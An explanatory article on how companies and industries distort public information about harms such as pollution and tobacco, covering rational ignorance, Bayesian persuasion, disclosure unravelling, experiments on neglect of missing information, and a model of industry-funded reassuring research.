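# Distortion of public information about harms and the public demand for regulation

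## Why information about shared harms is easy to distort

The distortion of public information about harms is a subject in political economy, the study of how economic interests and political decisions shape each other. It concerns companies, industry groups and governments that know more than the public about the damage an activity does and gain when the public worries less. Much of the research is motivated by air pollution, tobacco and climate change. The same concern now applies to developers of artificial intelligence (AI), who are often the first to see their own systems fail.

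Suppose a factory on the edge of a town emits a gas, and the company that owns it has measurements showing that the gas damages the lungs of people who live nearby. The neighbours have no measurements. They smell something on some days, and a few of them cough, but people cough for many reasons. A filter would stop the gas, but the company will install one only if the town requires it. The company is the *informed actor*, meaning a company, industry group or government that knows more about a harm than the public does.

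The damage to the neighbours' lungs is an *externality*, a harm or benefit to people outside the transaction that causes it, which here is the trade between the factory and its customers. Clean air is a *public good*, meaning that everyone in the town enjoys it whether or not they paid for it, and one person's breathing leaves no less for the next. Economists call such goods non-excludable and non-rival, and Viscusi and Gayer, in the Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy, note that markets are likely to undersupply them. Nobody can sell clean air to just the one household willing to pay for it, because the house next door would get it free. So the town needs a rule, and whether it gets one depends on the *demand for regulation*: how strict a rule citizens want, or how many of them want one, given what they believe about the harm. Residents of two towns with identical air can want different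 rules because they have heard different things.

Information about a harm shapes the law in four steps. An informed actor, such as a company, knows something about the harm. The public hears a version of it, which may be complete, partial, slanted or false. People form beliefs from what they hear. Those beliefs determine which rule they support and, through politics, which rule they get. A company that wants a lenient rule does not need to bribe officials if it can control what the public hears.

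*Opinion Dynamics with Conflicting Interests* (Mellacher, 2021) uses a computer simulation to link a polluter's profits, its advertising, public opinion and the law. One polluter lives among 999 other people. The law is a number from 0, which forbids pollution, to 1, which gives the polluter maximum profit. Everyone starts by believing that 0.5 is best. In each round, people talk and move part of the way towards each other's opinion. With a persuasion setting of 0.1, for instance, someone at 0.5 who hears from someone at 1 moves to 0.55. The polluter spends all its profits on advertisements, which shift opinions in the same way. A small share of the others then learns which law is truly best for them (Mellacher suggests that people might learn this from heatwaves and natural disasters in the real world). Everyone votes, and the median belief becomes law. That law determines the polluter's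 next profits, and so how much it spends on advertisements.

In the simulation, higher values of the law are more lenient. When everyone knows their own interest, the law settles at 0. When only the polluter does, the whole population ends up believing in a law of 1. If a few of the others learn the truth each round and nobody advertises, the law stays close to 0. With advertising, the law stays above 0 under a much wider range of conditions as the maximum profit rises, because the polluter's profits under a lenient law fund the campaign to keep it lenient. The simulated people drift towards whatever they hear, regardless of who paid for it, and at the highest profit setting the polluter can afford to reach about half the population every round. The simulation shows how the chain could work, but it doesn't measure how often it does.

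### Why citizens leave claims unchecked

Real neighbours could, in principle, ask who paid, read the toxicology or hire a laboratory, but most will not. The economist Anthony Downs explained why. *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957) starts from the fact that obtaining and absorbing information takes scarce time and money. His book *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) adds that a single vote "is lost in a sea of other votes", so voters get the same government whether or not they study the question. Downs called the outcome *rational ignorance*, which means staying uninformed because learning takes more time and money than it is worth to the learner.

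Suppose that a filter would cost each household in the town $400 a year, through higher prices and lower wages, and that the illness, if the gas causes it, costs each household $1,000 a year. The filter is then worth $600 a year to each household, or $6 million a year to a town of 10,000 households. Suppose also that checking the company's claim takes $200 worth of a household's time and money, and that one better-informed household raises the chance of the right rule by one in 10,000. That household would spend $200 for an expected gain of six cents a year.

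The households could pool their money and pay for one good test, but each may be tempted by *free-riding*, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Every household gains from the test result whether or not it contributed, so each has a reason to wait for the rest. Mancur Olson argued in 1965, as Mellacher summarises him, that this makes large groups harder to organise than small ones and lets small groups advance their interests more effectively. The company acts alone and keeps all the money it saves if a strict rule fails, so it has good reason to spend money on influencing what the town believes. Correcting a false claim about the air is also a public good, and the town undersupplies it for the same reason that it undersupplies clean air.

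Downs argued that uncertain voters need facts, but the people who supply them want a particular decision and choose facts that favour it. This selection sways votes even if every statement is true, so people with the resources to supply information gain more influence than their own votes would give them.

Jeffrey Friedman criticises the theory in *Ignorance Yes Rational No* (2013), an essay for Cato Unbound. He points out that ignorance is a rational choice only for voters who know how little their vote counts, and perhaps most have never considered the matter. The factory's neighbours leave the company's claim unchecked either way, but the remedy depends on the reason. People who have decided that checking is not worth the trouble should respond to information that is easier to get, whereas people who do not suspect that there is anything to check need someone to alert them. The theory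 also has to explain why people bother to vote when a single vote counts for so little. Somin (2006), in *Knowledge about Ignorance*, answers that voting can be rational even when becoming well informed is not, which is plausible because voting takes much less time. He adds that rational ignorance also leads citizens to make poor use of the information they do have.

### How readers revise their beliefs

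How much damage a distorted report does depends on how people read it. Economists' benchmark for good reading is *Bayes' rule*, a formula for revising a belief when evidence arrives:

P(harm, given the result) = P(harm) × P(the result, if there is harm) ÷ P(the result)

Suppose the neighbours initially think there is a 30 percent chance that the gas is harmful. A laboratory test comes back positive 80 percent of the time if the gas is harmful and 20 percent of the time if it is not. The overall chance of a positive result is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. After a positive result, the neighbours should put the chance of harm at 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 63 percent. After a negative result, they should put it at 0.06 ÷ 0.62, or about 10 percent.

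The average of those two beliefs, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 30 percent, which is where the neighbours began. This average always equals the starting belief, whatever the test or the starting belief, because someone who expected a test to leave them calmer on average should already be calmer. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) prove in *Bayesian Persuasion* that this is the only restriction Bayes' rule places on the distribution of beliefs that evidence can produce.

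The company could instead run the test itself, repeat it until it gets a negative result, and publish only that one. A *naive reader*, who does not allow for the company's motives, treats the result as a single honest test and lowers their estimate of the probability that the gas is harmful to 10 percent. The company can produce this drop every time, so naive readers underestimate the risk on average. A *sceptical reader* allows for the company's motives. Little (2023), a review of formal models of persuasion, considers only readers of this kind, who understand the speaker's strategy and update by Bayes' rule. Such a reader knows that the company would eventually get a negative result whether or not the gas is harmful, so they learn nothing from it and keep their estimate at 30 percent.

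Distortion cannot fool sceptical readers on average, but it can deprive them of information they need to protect themselves. In this town, a filter costs $400 and an illness costs $1,000, so the filter is worth buying once the chance of harm passes 40 percent. If the gas is harmful, an honest test would have raised a reader's estimate above 40 percent four times out of five. The company's test leaves the sceptical reader's estimate at 30 percent, so they don't buy the filter. The average covers both the case where the gas is harmful and the case where it is harmless, so sceptical neighbours can still underestimate the danger when the gas is harmful.

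The average belief that a test is expected to produce also depends on the starting beliefs of whoever calculates it. A company already certain that its gas is harmful would expect an honest test to raise the neighbours' belief in the harm to about 52 percent on average, well above their starting point. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study persuasion between people whose starting beliefs differ. By contrast, when the politician and bureaucrat in their example share a starting belief, the politician cannot design any experiment that makes the bureaucrat work harder on average.

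Even when both sides start with the same belief and the audience is fully sceptical, a sender can benefit if the audience changes its decision once its belief reaches a threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both think that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the outcome honestly. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions for 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. It flags 60 percent of all defendants, and the judge convicts them all, even though she knows how the investigation works and that only half of them are guilty. Her estimate of the chance of guilt is 50 percent for each flagged defendant and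 zero for the rest, which still averages 30 percent.

The factory can use the same strategy as the prosecutor. If the town starts out 70 percent sure that the gas is harmful and regulates only if it is more than 50 percent sure, the company can commission a study that always clears a harmless gas and clears a harmful one three times in seven. The company will then escape the rule 60 percent of the time, twice as often as with a perfect study. This assumes that the company commits to publishing whatever it finds, which arguably no real company does. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) relaxes that assumption and shows that a sender who can withhold results can still do equally well, even when the reader knows this. The proof requires that the sender can always run at least one experiment and that the reader has some "punishing" response that the sender would never prefer to the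 outcomes it is aiming for.

### Whose beliefs set the rule

A belief about harm changes the law only if the government acts on it. *Manufacturing Doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2015) models an industry that pays for reassuring evidence. It calls a government *technocratic* if it regulates by scientists' up-to-date beliefs about harm and *populist* if it regulates by citizens' beliefs. In the model, both kinds of government want the best for citizens but differ over whose estimate of the danger to use. Suppose scientists put the chance of harm from the gas at 63 percent and the naive neighbours put it at 10 percent. A technocratic government weighs an expected $630 of illness against a $400 filter and orders the filter, while a populist government weighs $100 against $400 and does not.

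The distinction grew out of a puzzle in which the public errs the other way. Portney (1992), in *Trouble in Happyville*, asked readers to imagine themselves as Director of Environmental Protection in a community of 1,000 adults. Everyone believes that a natural substance in the drinking water causes cancer, and each would truly pay $1,000 a year to remove it. The ten best risk assessors in the world find no sign that it does, and each would stake their professional reputation on the substance being harmless. The Director has explained this repeatedly, but nobody believes it. The puzzle is whether the annual benefits of cleaning the water are $1 million, the total residents would pay, or zero.

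Portney then changed the story so that the substance came from industry and someone sued the polluter. He asked whether a reader who had answered $1 million would also support $1 million a year in damages, even if the assessors still found nothing. This second question is difficult for anyone who counts relief from fear as a benefit, because a company would now pay for a harm that the experts do not think exists. Portney left both questions open and invited readers to send in their answers.

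In *Regulation in Happyville*, Salanié and Treich (2009) compare what different Directors would do. A populist Director, who maximises welfare as measured by the residents' pessimistic beliefs, may clean the water. A Director they call paternalistic, who goes by his own belief that the water is fine, may also clean it, because he has to consider how residents respond to regulation. For example, if frightened people would otherwise spend heavily on bottled water, a treatment plant with no medical value could still leave them better off. Residents' beliefs can therefore change the best policy even for a government that thinks those beliefs are wrong.

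The defence of the populist Director, that the money and the fear both belong to the residents, is weaker in the factory town because the company helped shape what people believe. Bramoullé and Orset observe that earlier work typically took such misperceptions as given, whereas in their model industry helps to produce them. Technocratic government does not fully protect against misperception either. Brookings' *Behavioral Public Choice* argues that policymakers have their own biases, and gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which puts more weight on losses from a risky drug than on gains from a useful one. Scientists who have never seen the company's measurements will also misjudge the gas.

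The models therefore reach different conclusions largely because they start from different assumptions about who reads naively, what anyone can verify and who decides.

| Model | How the audience reads | What the sender can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamenica and Gentzkow | Sceptically | Design a study, then report it honestly | One decision-maker |
| *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* | Sceptically | Choose studies and withhold results, but not misreport them | One decision-maker |
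| Bramoullé and Orset | Naively | Pay for evidence of safety that passes as science | A populist government |
| Mellacher | By drifting towards what they hear | Buy advertisements | The median voter |

The assumption about how people read the evidence matters most, and some indirect evidence bears on it. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobby that funds research to sway a rational politician whose policy moves smoothly with her beliefs. The lobby funds a fully revealing study if its preferences respond strongly enough to what is best for society, and otherwise funds none. A slanted study is never the uniquely best choice. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow infer that the intended audience is probably not fully rational, unless the lobby cannot commit to honest reporting or its payoffs differ from those in their example. Bramoullé and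 Orset offer a milder explanation, that citizens may be fully rational but not know that the industry paid for the research.

Verification matters most when the company publishes nothing. A sceptical neighbour who knows that the measurements exist will wonder why the company withholds them, and may assume the worst. Economists use the term *unravelling* for the argument that such suspicion forces companies to disclose everything. The argument fails if the neighbour doesn't know that anyone measured the gas.

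## Withholding what is known

*Withholding* means not publishing something one knows, without saying anything false. A company does this when it measures its gas and publishes nothing. Withholding costs almost nothing and leaves no false statement for a journalist to expose. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately that, under certain conditions, it fails through a process called unravelling. People assume the worst about a company that stays silent, so any company with something better to report discloses it.

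### How unravelling works

Imagine many towns, each with its own factory. The harm from a factory's gas, h, ranges from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the worst possible). Every value is equally likely, so the average is 0.5. Each company has measured the harm from its gas, and its town knows that it has. The company can publish its measurement, which anyone can check, or say nothing. It wants its town to believe that the harm is as low as possible.

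Suppose the towns start by assuming that a silent company's gas has the average harm, 0.5. A company whose gas measures 0.3 then looks better if it publishes, and so does every other company below 0.5. The companies above 0.5 stay silent, but their gases average 0.75, so the towns have underestimated the harm. Once the towns assume 0.75 for every silent company, the companies between 0.5 and 0.75 also look better if they publish. The companies that remain silent now average 0.875. When the towns adjust to that figure, the companies below 0.875 publish, and the average among the rest rises to about 0.94. This continues until only the companies with the most harmful gas stay silent, and every town knows that a silent company's gas is among the worst.

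These rounds don't have to happen one after another. The theory assumes that everyone thinks the whole chain through in advance, so companies publish straight away. If real people did this, no town would need a law to make companies publish what they know.

The argument holds only if the towns know that the company has measured its gas and can check what it publishes. If they couldn't check, every company would claim a harm of 0, and a company with clean gas would have no way to set itself apart.

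Full disclosure also requires that publishing have little downside for companies. Suppose the measurements would reveal something about the production process to competitors, and a company minds this as much as a rise of 0.1 in perceived harm. Then only companies below 0.8 publish, and the towns assume that the silent companies are at 0.9. A company at 0.85 would improve its standing by only 0.05 if it published, which is half of what it would need to offset the downside. A downside equal to a tenth of the scale therefore leaves the worst fifth of the measurements unpublished.

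Finally, the towns must apply their scepticism at every step of the reasoning. A town that stops after the first step assumes that every silent company is at 0.75, so a company at 0.9 benefits from staying silent.

### When the company may have nothing to publish

Real neighbours seldom know what a company has measured. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that unravelling stops partway if a silent company might have no information, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon extended his analysis in 1988. They wrote about managers and investors, but their reasoning also applies to the factory towns.

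Let λ (lambda) be the probability that a company has measured its gas. The towns know λ, but they can't tell whether a particular company has measured its gas. A company that hasn't measured cannot prove it. Everything else stays as before.

Let t be the harm that a town attributes to a silent company. A company that has measured the harm from its gas, h, will publish the result if h is below t, because publishing makes it look better than silence does, and will say nothing if h is above t. So t is both the town's belief about silent companies and the level of harm above which companies hide what they know.

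A sceptical town works out t by asking who stays silent. Some silent companies never measured. They make up a share 1 − λ of all companies, and their gases average 0.5. The rest measured their gas and got a result above t. They make up a share λ(1 − t) of all companies, and their gases average (1 + t)/2, halfway between t and 1. The town's belief must equal the average across everyone who is silent:

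t = [(1 − λ) × ½ + λ(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2] ÷ [(1 − λ) + λ(1 − t)]

Multiplying this out gives λt² − 2t + 1 = 0, and the solution that lies between 0 and 1 is:

t = 1 ÷ (1 + √(1 − λ))

| Chance that a company has measured (λ) | Companies hide any harm above | Share of all companies that are silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 32% | 68% |
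| 0.99 | 0.91 | 10% | 90% |

Companies hide the worst harms because all silent companies are perceived as equally harmful, while those that publish are perceived as more harmful the worse their results. If λ is 0.9, every silent company has a perceived harm of 0.76, regardless of how harmful its gas is. Silence would make a company at 0.2 look more harmful than it is, but it lowers the perceived harm of a company at 0.95 by 0.19. Companies can hide bad results this way because towns cannot distinguish them from companies that never measured. Those that never measured are worse off as a result, since their gases average 0.5 but towns treat them as if they were at 0.76.

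A company can hide a bad result even when the towns have little doubt that it has measured its gas. When 99 companies in 100 have measured, the worst 9 percent of results still go unpublished. For that to fall to the worst 1 percent, all but about one company in 10,000 would have to have measured, and the towns would have to know it. A company can also add to the doubt by choosing not to measure, and it has more reason to do so if the law would make it publish a bad result.

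### What silence does to perceived harm

If 90 percent of companies have measured how harmful their gases are and the towns are sceptical, 68 percent of all companies publish, and the average harm of their gases is 0.38. The towns assume a harm of 0.76 for each of the remaining 32 percent. Average perceived harm across all the towns is therefore 0.5, which matches the true average, as Bayes' rule requires when readers are sceptical. The towns overestimate the harm from some silent companies and underestimate it from others, and these errors cancel out.

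Naive towns ignore silence. They put a silent company at 0.5, where they started, so companies now hide everything above 0.5 instead of everything above 0.76. Half of the companies that have measured publish, with an average harm of 0.25, and the towns put everyone else at 0.5. The average perceived harm is:

(λ/2) × 0.25 + (1 − λ/2) × 0.5 = 0.5 − 0.125λ

If λ is 0.9, this comes to 0.39, although the true average is still 0.5. A higher λ lowers the average estimate further here, because companies with more measurements have more good news to publish and more bad news to leave out. The average falls because towns with cleaner gas hear about it and towns with dirtier gas do not, but it cannot fall below 0.375 in this example. Silence alone never makes a naive town think better of its own company than it did at the start, so a company with bad gas has to do more than keep quiet if it wants its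 town to be calmer than before.

Even sceptical towns can be misled almost as badly if they underestimate how much the companies know. Suppose 90 percent of companies have measured their gas but the towns believe only 10 percent have. By the formula above, the towns put a silent company at 0.51, barely worse than average. Companies hide any measurement above that level, and average perceived harm is again about 0.39. In this model, withholding lowers average perceived harm only if readers are naive or unaware that there is anything to disclose.

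However, towns whose estimates are correct on average may still not demand the right rules. If the sceptical towns with λ at 0.9 demand a filter only when they think the harm is above 0.8, the 18% of companies that know their gas is worse than that won't have to install one, because they won't publish and their towns will estimate the harm at 0.76. The companies that are hiding something have an average harm of 0.88, so the towns underestimate the danger where a rule would do the most good. If the threshold were 0.7, towns would demand filters from all silent companies, including those that had never measured their gas, which might be clean.

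### Whether people read silence as bad news

The outcome depends on how many people behave like the naive towns. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen, at least when they did not get repeated feedback.

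Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they thought receivers would act, and these beliefs were accurate on average. So the senders stayed silent because of how they judged their audience, not out of habit or embarrassment. A company with a public relations department can presumably judge its audience at least as well.

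The receivers in that game faced a person who had chosen to keep something back. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) describes an experiment in which a computer withheld information by a rule that participants knew. The computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned more the closer their estimate was to the average of the six. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side of 100 they had guessed, and left out the others except where it needed some to reach a minimum of three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could begin.

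In one task the six numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. A participant who saw 150 and guessed "above" would then see 110, 150 and 110, and these four numbers average 130. But the two missing numbers must be below 100, where the average draw is 70, and filling in 70 for each brings the estimate down to 110. The 74 participants who had to work this out for themselves gave an average answer of 119. A control group of 38 people had the same information but saw a 70 in place of each missing number, and their average answer was 110.

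Over eight such tasks, people's answers fell roughly 40 to 60 percent of the way from the correct answer to the answer of someone who ignored the missing numbers entirely. Because of this error, participants who had to allow for the missing numbers could expect to earn €6.33 from their estimates, compared with €10.32 in the control group.

Just over half of the participants followed a stable rule across tasks, and 87 percent of those were either exactly right or ignored the missing numbers completely. The simple division into sceptical and naive readers therefore describes this group rather well. The other participants were less consistent, but they also tended to ignore the missing numbers.

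Enke then tested whether participants knew that numbers were missing and failed to correct for it, or never thought about the missing numbers. In one variation, the computer left out numbers at random, so there was no slant to correct. Many people still averaged what was on the screen. In another, the missing numbers were just as easy to infer, since each had to be a 70, but the arithmetic was harder, and people ignored them more often. When the screen showed a simple reminder to think about the numbers they did not see, neglect fell by about half. These results suggest that many participants could have allowed for the missing numbers but didn't think of them.

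The experiments leave some doubt about how much experience helps. Jin and colleagues limit their finding to people who do not get repeated feedback, which suggests that feedback may make people more suspicious. But Enke gave one group six practice tasks, telling them the right answers as they went, and they showed no sign of doing better afterwards. The question matters less for the factory's neighbours, who get hardly any feedback. If the company never publishes its measurements, they cannot check their guess.

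*Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023) reports strong evidence of the same mistake in an investment game in which people could learn from the outcomes of others. The mistake was more severe when the others were more sophisticated. The likely reason is that skilled investors turn down more of the bad projects, and unfunded projects produce no bad outcomes to observe, so the remaining evidence looks better to someone who forgets that it was selected.

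Unravelling can fail even if naive readers are a minority. Across three versions of Enke's task, 51 of 224 participants ignored the missing numbers completely or almost completely. Suppose a quarter of a town does the same, the rest are fully sceptical, and everyone knows the company has measured its gas. If the company stays silent, the naive quarter estimates its level at 0.5. If it hides everything above 0.8, the others estimate 0.9, so the town's average estimate is 0.8. A company that cares about this average therefore hides the worst fifth of results. If half the town is naive, it hides the worst third.

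If a company only needs to win a majority vote, hiding results gains it nothing when a quarter of the town is naive, because the middle voter is a sceptic. Once more than half the town is naive, the company can hide all results above 0.5. The damage from a given amount of naivety may therefore range from none to a great deal, depending on how rules are made.

### Films that critics did not see

The laboratory results come from short games with small stakes, but film releases provide evidence from ordinary life. Studios usually show a film to critics before releasing it, but sometimes they do not, which the trade calls a *cold opening*. The conditions for unravelling are mostly met, because a studio knows how good its film is and critics can quickly tell the public. Filmgoers who reasoned carefully would conclude that a film without reviews is probably bad, and studios would then withhold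 only the very worst films from critics.

*To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) found that, among 1,303 widely released films, a cold opening was associated with 10 to 30 percent more domestic box-office revenue. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) examined 1,414 films that opened in the United States between 2000 and 2009, of which 163 opened cold. The cold-opened films were mostly poor, with an average critics' score of 30 out of 100 and none as high as 67. If audiences had guessed this, the films should have earned about as much as equally bad films that critics had reviewed. Instead, they earned 35 to 55 percent more than films that were similarly likely to open cold but did not.

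Other data also fit the idea that audiences had expected better films. Users of an online film database rated cold-opened films about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than comparable films that critics had seen in advance. The extra revenue was also smaller abroad, especially in Mexico, where films typically came out after the American reviews were available.

Yet Brown and colleagues warn against reading the revenue figures as the effect of withholding. Studios choose which films to keep from critics, and no studio in the data withheld a really good one, so nobody can observe how such a film would have sold. Some unmeasured quality, most obviously an excellent trailer for an awful film, might also both lead studios to withhold a film and increase its sales. If trailers were the explanation, studios should spend heavily on advertising when they open such films cold, but in the data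 unusually heavy spending went with lower revenue for cold openings. This counts against the trailer explanation but doesn't rule out others.

The results also differ between periods. From 2000 to 2005, studios withheld about 6 percent of films from critics before release, and the researchers found no statistically significant gain in revenue. From 2006 to 2009, the share was about 18 percent and the gain was clear. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios at first overestimated their audiences, then noticed that unreviewed films often did well, and learned faster than filmgoers did. They acknowledge that this is a guess, but it is consistent with the laboratory results, in which senders held accurate beliefs.

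Brown and colleagues explain audiences' behaviour with a model in which people stop at different points in the chain of reasoning behind unravelling. Some filmgoers don't take the first step, and assume that a film without reviews is of average quality, 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. Others assume that studios withhold every below-average film, which puts an unreviewed film at 25, and reason no further. This model fitted the data better than one in which everyone follows the reasoning to the end. But Brown and colleagues note that many filmgoers may not know which films were withheld from critics, so some of the extra revenue could come from people who would have been suspicious if they had known.

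People can reasonably be expected to be at least as naive about pollution as about films. A filmgoer who misreads a silence loses an evening and the price of a ticket and finds out the same night, while a neighbour who misreads the company's silence may not find out for decades, if ever, and has little reason to think about it. But a town has newspapers, doctors and campaigners, and only one of them needs to notice what is missing and tell the others. When a line of text on a screen pointed out what was missing to Enke's participants, it removed about half of the error, but whoever wrote that line knew that the numbers existed, which people in the town may not.

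## Producing evidence of safety

*Manufactured reassurance* is evidence or claims of safety that someone produces to lower perceived harm. A company that wants its neighbours to worry less has to tell them something, and it has good reason to make its claims look scientific.

American cigarette companies are a well-documented case. In 1952 *Reader's Digest* publicized research linking smoking to cancer, and by 1954 the companies had set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they said would fund independent scientists. Internal documents from one company, cited by Bramoullé and Orset, show that the companies wanted the committee to convince the public that the hazards of smoking were unproven. Glaeser and Ujhelyi (2006), in *Regulating Misinformation*, recount how the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow asked the committee's scientific director whether anyone had identified cancer-causing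 agents in cigarettes. "None whatsoever", he answered. According to Bramoullé and Orset, other industries have hired dissenting scientists, written papers for academics to sign and placed experts on advisory panels, generally while hiding their involvement.

### How much reassurance an industry buys

*Manufacturing Doubt* asks how much of this evidence an industry would pay for, and when it would stop. In its numerical example, emitting e units of pollution brings the industry benefits of 20e − e², which are highest at 10 units. Scientists do not know whether the pollution is harmful. If it is, the damage is 10e + ½e², and if it isn't, the damage is zero. Scientists put the probability of harm at p. A technocratic government, which goes by the scientists' belief, sets the limit where one more unit of pollution would add as much to expected damage as to benefits:

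e = (20 − 10p) ÷ (2 + p)

The limit is 10 if scientists are sure the pollution is harmless and about 3.3 if they are sure it is harmful. A populist government uses the same formula but with the citizens' belief, q, in place of p.

Scientists learn from experiments, each of which gives the right answer with probability 0.647. A reassuring result is therefore 0.647 ÷ 0.353, or 1.83, times as likely if the pollution is harmless as if it is harmful. This ratio, ρ (rho), measures the strength of one piece of evidence. The industry can buy reassuring evidence at a price of 5 per piece, in the same units as its benefits, and citizens give each piece the weight of an independent experiment. If the industry buys m pieces, citizens believe:

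q = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)ρ^m)

For example, if scientists put the probability of harm at 50 percent, one piece of evidence of safety lowers citizens' estimate to 35 percent and a second lowers it to 23 percent. The citizens apply Bayes' rule correctly, but to evidence that the industry would have bought whether or not its pollution was harmful.

The value to the industry of slightly more evidence of safety depends on what citizens already believe. When they put the chance of harm at 10 percent, the rule is already lenient, and further evidence adds to the industry's benefits at a rate of only 0.9 per piece. At 30 percent the rate is 5, which just covers the price of the evidence, and at 50 percent it is 7.8. At 90 percent it falls to 3.2, because people who are nearly certain of harm barely react to one contrary study.

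So the industry buys nothing while scientists put the chance of harm below 30 percent. When scientists are between 30 and 97 percent, it buys just enough to bring citizens down to 30 percent. That target doesn't move, because the value of the next piece depends only on the citizens' belief. But the gap between scientists and the target widens as scientists grow more worried, so the industry has to buy more:

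m = [ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) − ln(0.3 ÷ 0.7)] ÷ ln ρ

When scientists are 90 percent sure of the harm, the industry buys about five pieces of evidence ((2.20 + 0.85) ÷ 0.61), which lowers citizens' belief to 30 percent. The government then allows 7.4 units of pollution instead of 3.8. The industry's benefits rise from 61 to 93, so after paying 25 for the evidence it is about 7 better off. It loses money on the first pieces, until citizens' belief falls below about 83 percent, but later pieces change their belief much more and make up the loss. Once scientists are more than 97 percent sure, the early losses would exceed the later gains, so the industry stops buying evidence and citizens' belief jumps from 30 percent to the scientists' level.

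| Scientists' belief | Pieces of reassurance | Citizens' belief | Pollution allowed | Pollution a technocratic government would allow | Share of best attainable welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 20% | 8.2 | 8.2 | 100% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 30% | 7.4 | 6.0 | 95% |
| 70% | 2.8 | 30% | 7.4 | 4.8 | 71% |
| 90% | 5.0 | 30% | 7.4 | 3.8 | 10% |
| 95% | 6.3 | 30% | 7.4 | 3.6 | Below zero |
| 98% | 0 | 98% | 3.4 | 3.4 | 100% |

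Welfare means the industry's benefits minus the damage that scientists expect. The welfare loss is small while scientists are unsure, because the lenient rule is then close to the right one. The loss grows as the science becomes clearer, and once scientists are more than about 92 percent sure, people would be better off with no pollution and no industry. These figures leave out the money the industry spends on reassurance. When scientists are 90 percent sure, that spending is more than the total welfare that even a technocratic government could achieve.

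Bramoullé and Orset argue that the model explains why effective rules tend to come long after scientists agree, and why industries suddenly reverse their official positions, as they did on tobacco and climate change. The history fits, but they don't test the model against data, and other explanations also fit. Tobacco companies, for instance, may have reversed their position because of lawsuits that eventually cost them more than $200 billion. The model also treats each level of scientific belief separately, without carrying over what the public believed before. If people remember the reassuring studies they have already read, their belief should catch up with the scientists' slowly after the industry stops producing such studies, and the sudden shift in public belief that the model predicts may not happen.

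More accurate experiments can help the industry, because citizens can't tell its studies from independent ones and so find the evidence it pays for more persuasive too. When experiments have an accuracy of 0.611, the industry campaigns only if the scientists' belief is between 40 and 87 percent. At an accuracy of 0.647, that range widens to between 30 and 97 percent.

In the 2018 version of the article, Bramoullé and Orset identify a condition under which the industry produces more reassurance if the government taxes pollution than if it limits it. This is probably because under a tax, companies also pay for the pollution they still emit, so they gain more when citizens want a milder rule.

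### Who pays for independent research

The model then predicts how much independent research each kind of government would fund if it had to decide before the industry begins its campaign. A technocratic government values research because a better-informed rule does more good. In the example, it funds the most research when scientists start at 50 percent. It funds none when they start at 10 percent, or at 80 percent or more, because the results are then unlikely to change the rule enough to justify the cost.

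A populist government judges welfare by what citizens believe, and reassured citizens think a lenient rule serves them well. When scientists put the probability of harm at 90 percent and citizens put it at 30 percent, welfare is 63 by the citizens' belief but 2 by the scientists'. The government therefore shares some of the industry's interest in keeping citizens reassured, even though it takes no money from the industry.

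A populist government may fund too much research or too little. Suppose scientists initially put the probability of harm at 30 percent. If research lowers their estimate, citizens adopt the lower figure. If research raises it, the industry brings citizens back to 30 percent. Research can then only lower citizens' estimate, so the populist government funds more of it than a technocratic government would. When scientists start between 50 and 70 percent, the populist government funds less, because research would bring scientists closer to the truth and leave the industry less doubt to exploit.

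A populist government may even want research that revives a campaign the industry has abandoned. With the less accurate experiments, the industry gives up once scientists are more than 87 percent sure of the harm. Suppose they start at 90 percent and the government funds four experiments. About one time in five, the results are reassuring enough to bring scientists back below 87 percent. The industry then resumes its campaign and lowers citizens' belief to 40 percent. Scientists' belief stays at 90 percent on average, as Bayes' rule requires, but citizens' average belief falls to about 83 percent. Bramoullé and Orset find that funding four experiments lowers citizens' average belief the most.

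Their partial remedy is an independent funding agency, similar to the US National Science Foundation. The agency decides how much research to fund based on what scientists believe, while the populist government still sets the rule. They prove that welfare is then at least as high as when the populist government also controls research funding, but no higher than under a technocratic government. When scientists start at 90 percent, the populist government alone achieves about 10 percent of the best attainable welfare, and the agency raises this to about 53 percent.

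The agency does this by funding far more research than would otherwise be worth its cost, which leaves scientists close to certain and the industry little room to campaign. Bramoullé and Orset call this "scientific overkill". When scientists start at 50 percent or below, the agency funds almost nothing, because in the example some research would leave people worse off than none. An agency that deliberately keeps scientists ignorant would be hard to defend in public. The agency would also have to predict the industry's response accurately. A populist government has no reason of its own to create such an agency, because it can never do better than by controlling the funding itself, judged by citizens' beliefs.

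### When many companies share the benefit

Bramoullé and Orset treat the industry as a single buyer of evidence. If it consists of several companies, the denial of harm is a public good among them, and each is tempted to free-ride on the others. The town's households have the same temptation with an independent test of the gas.

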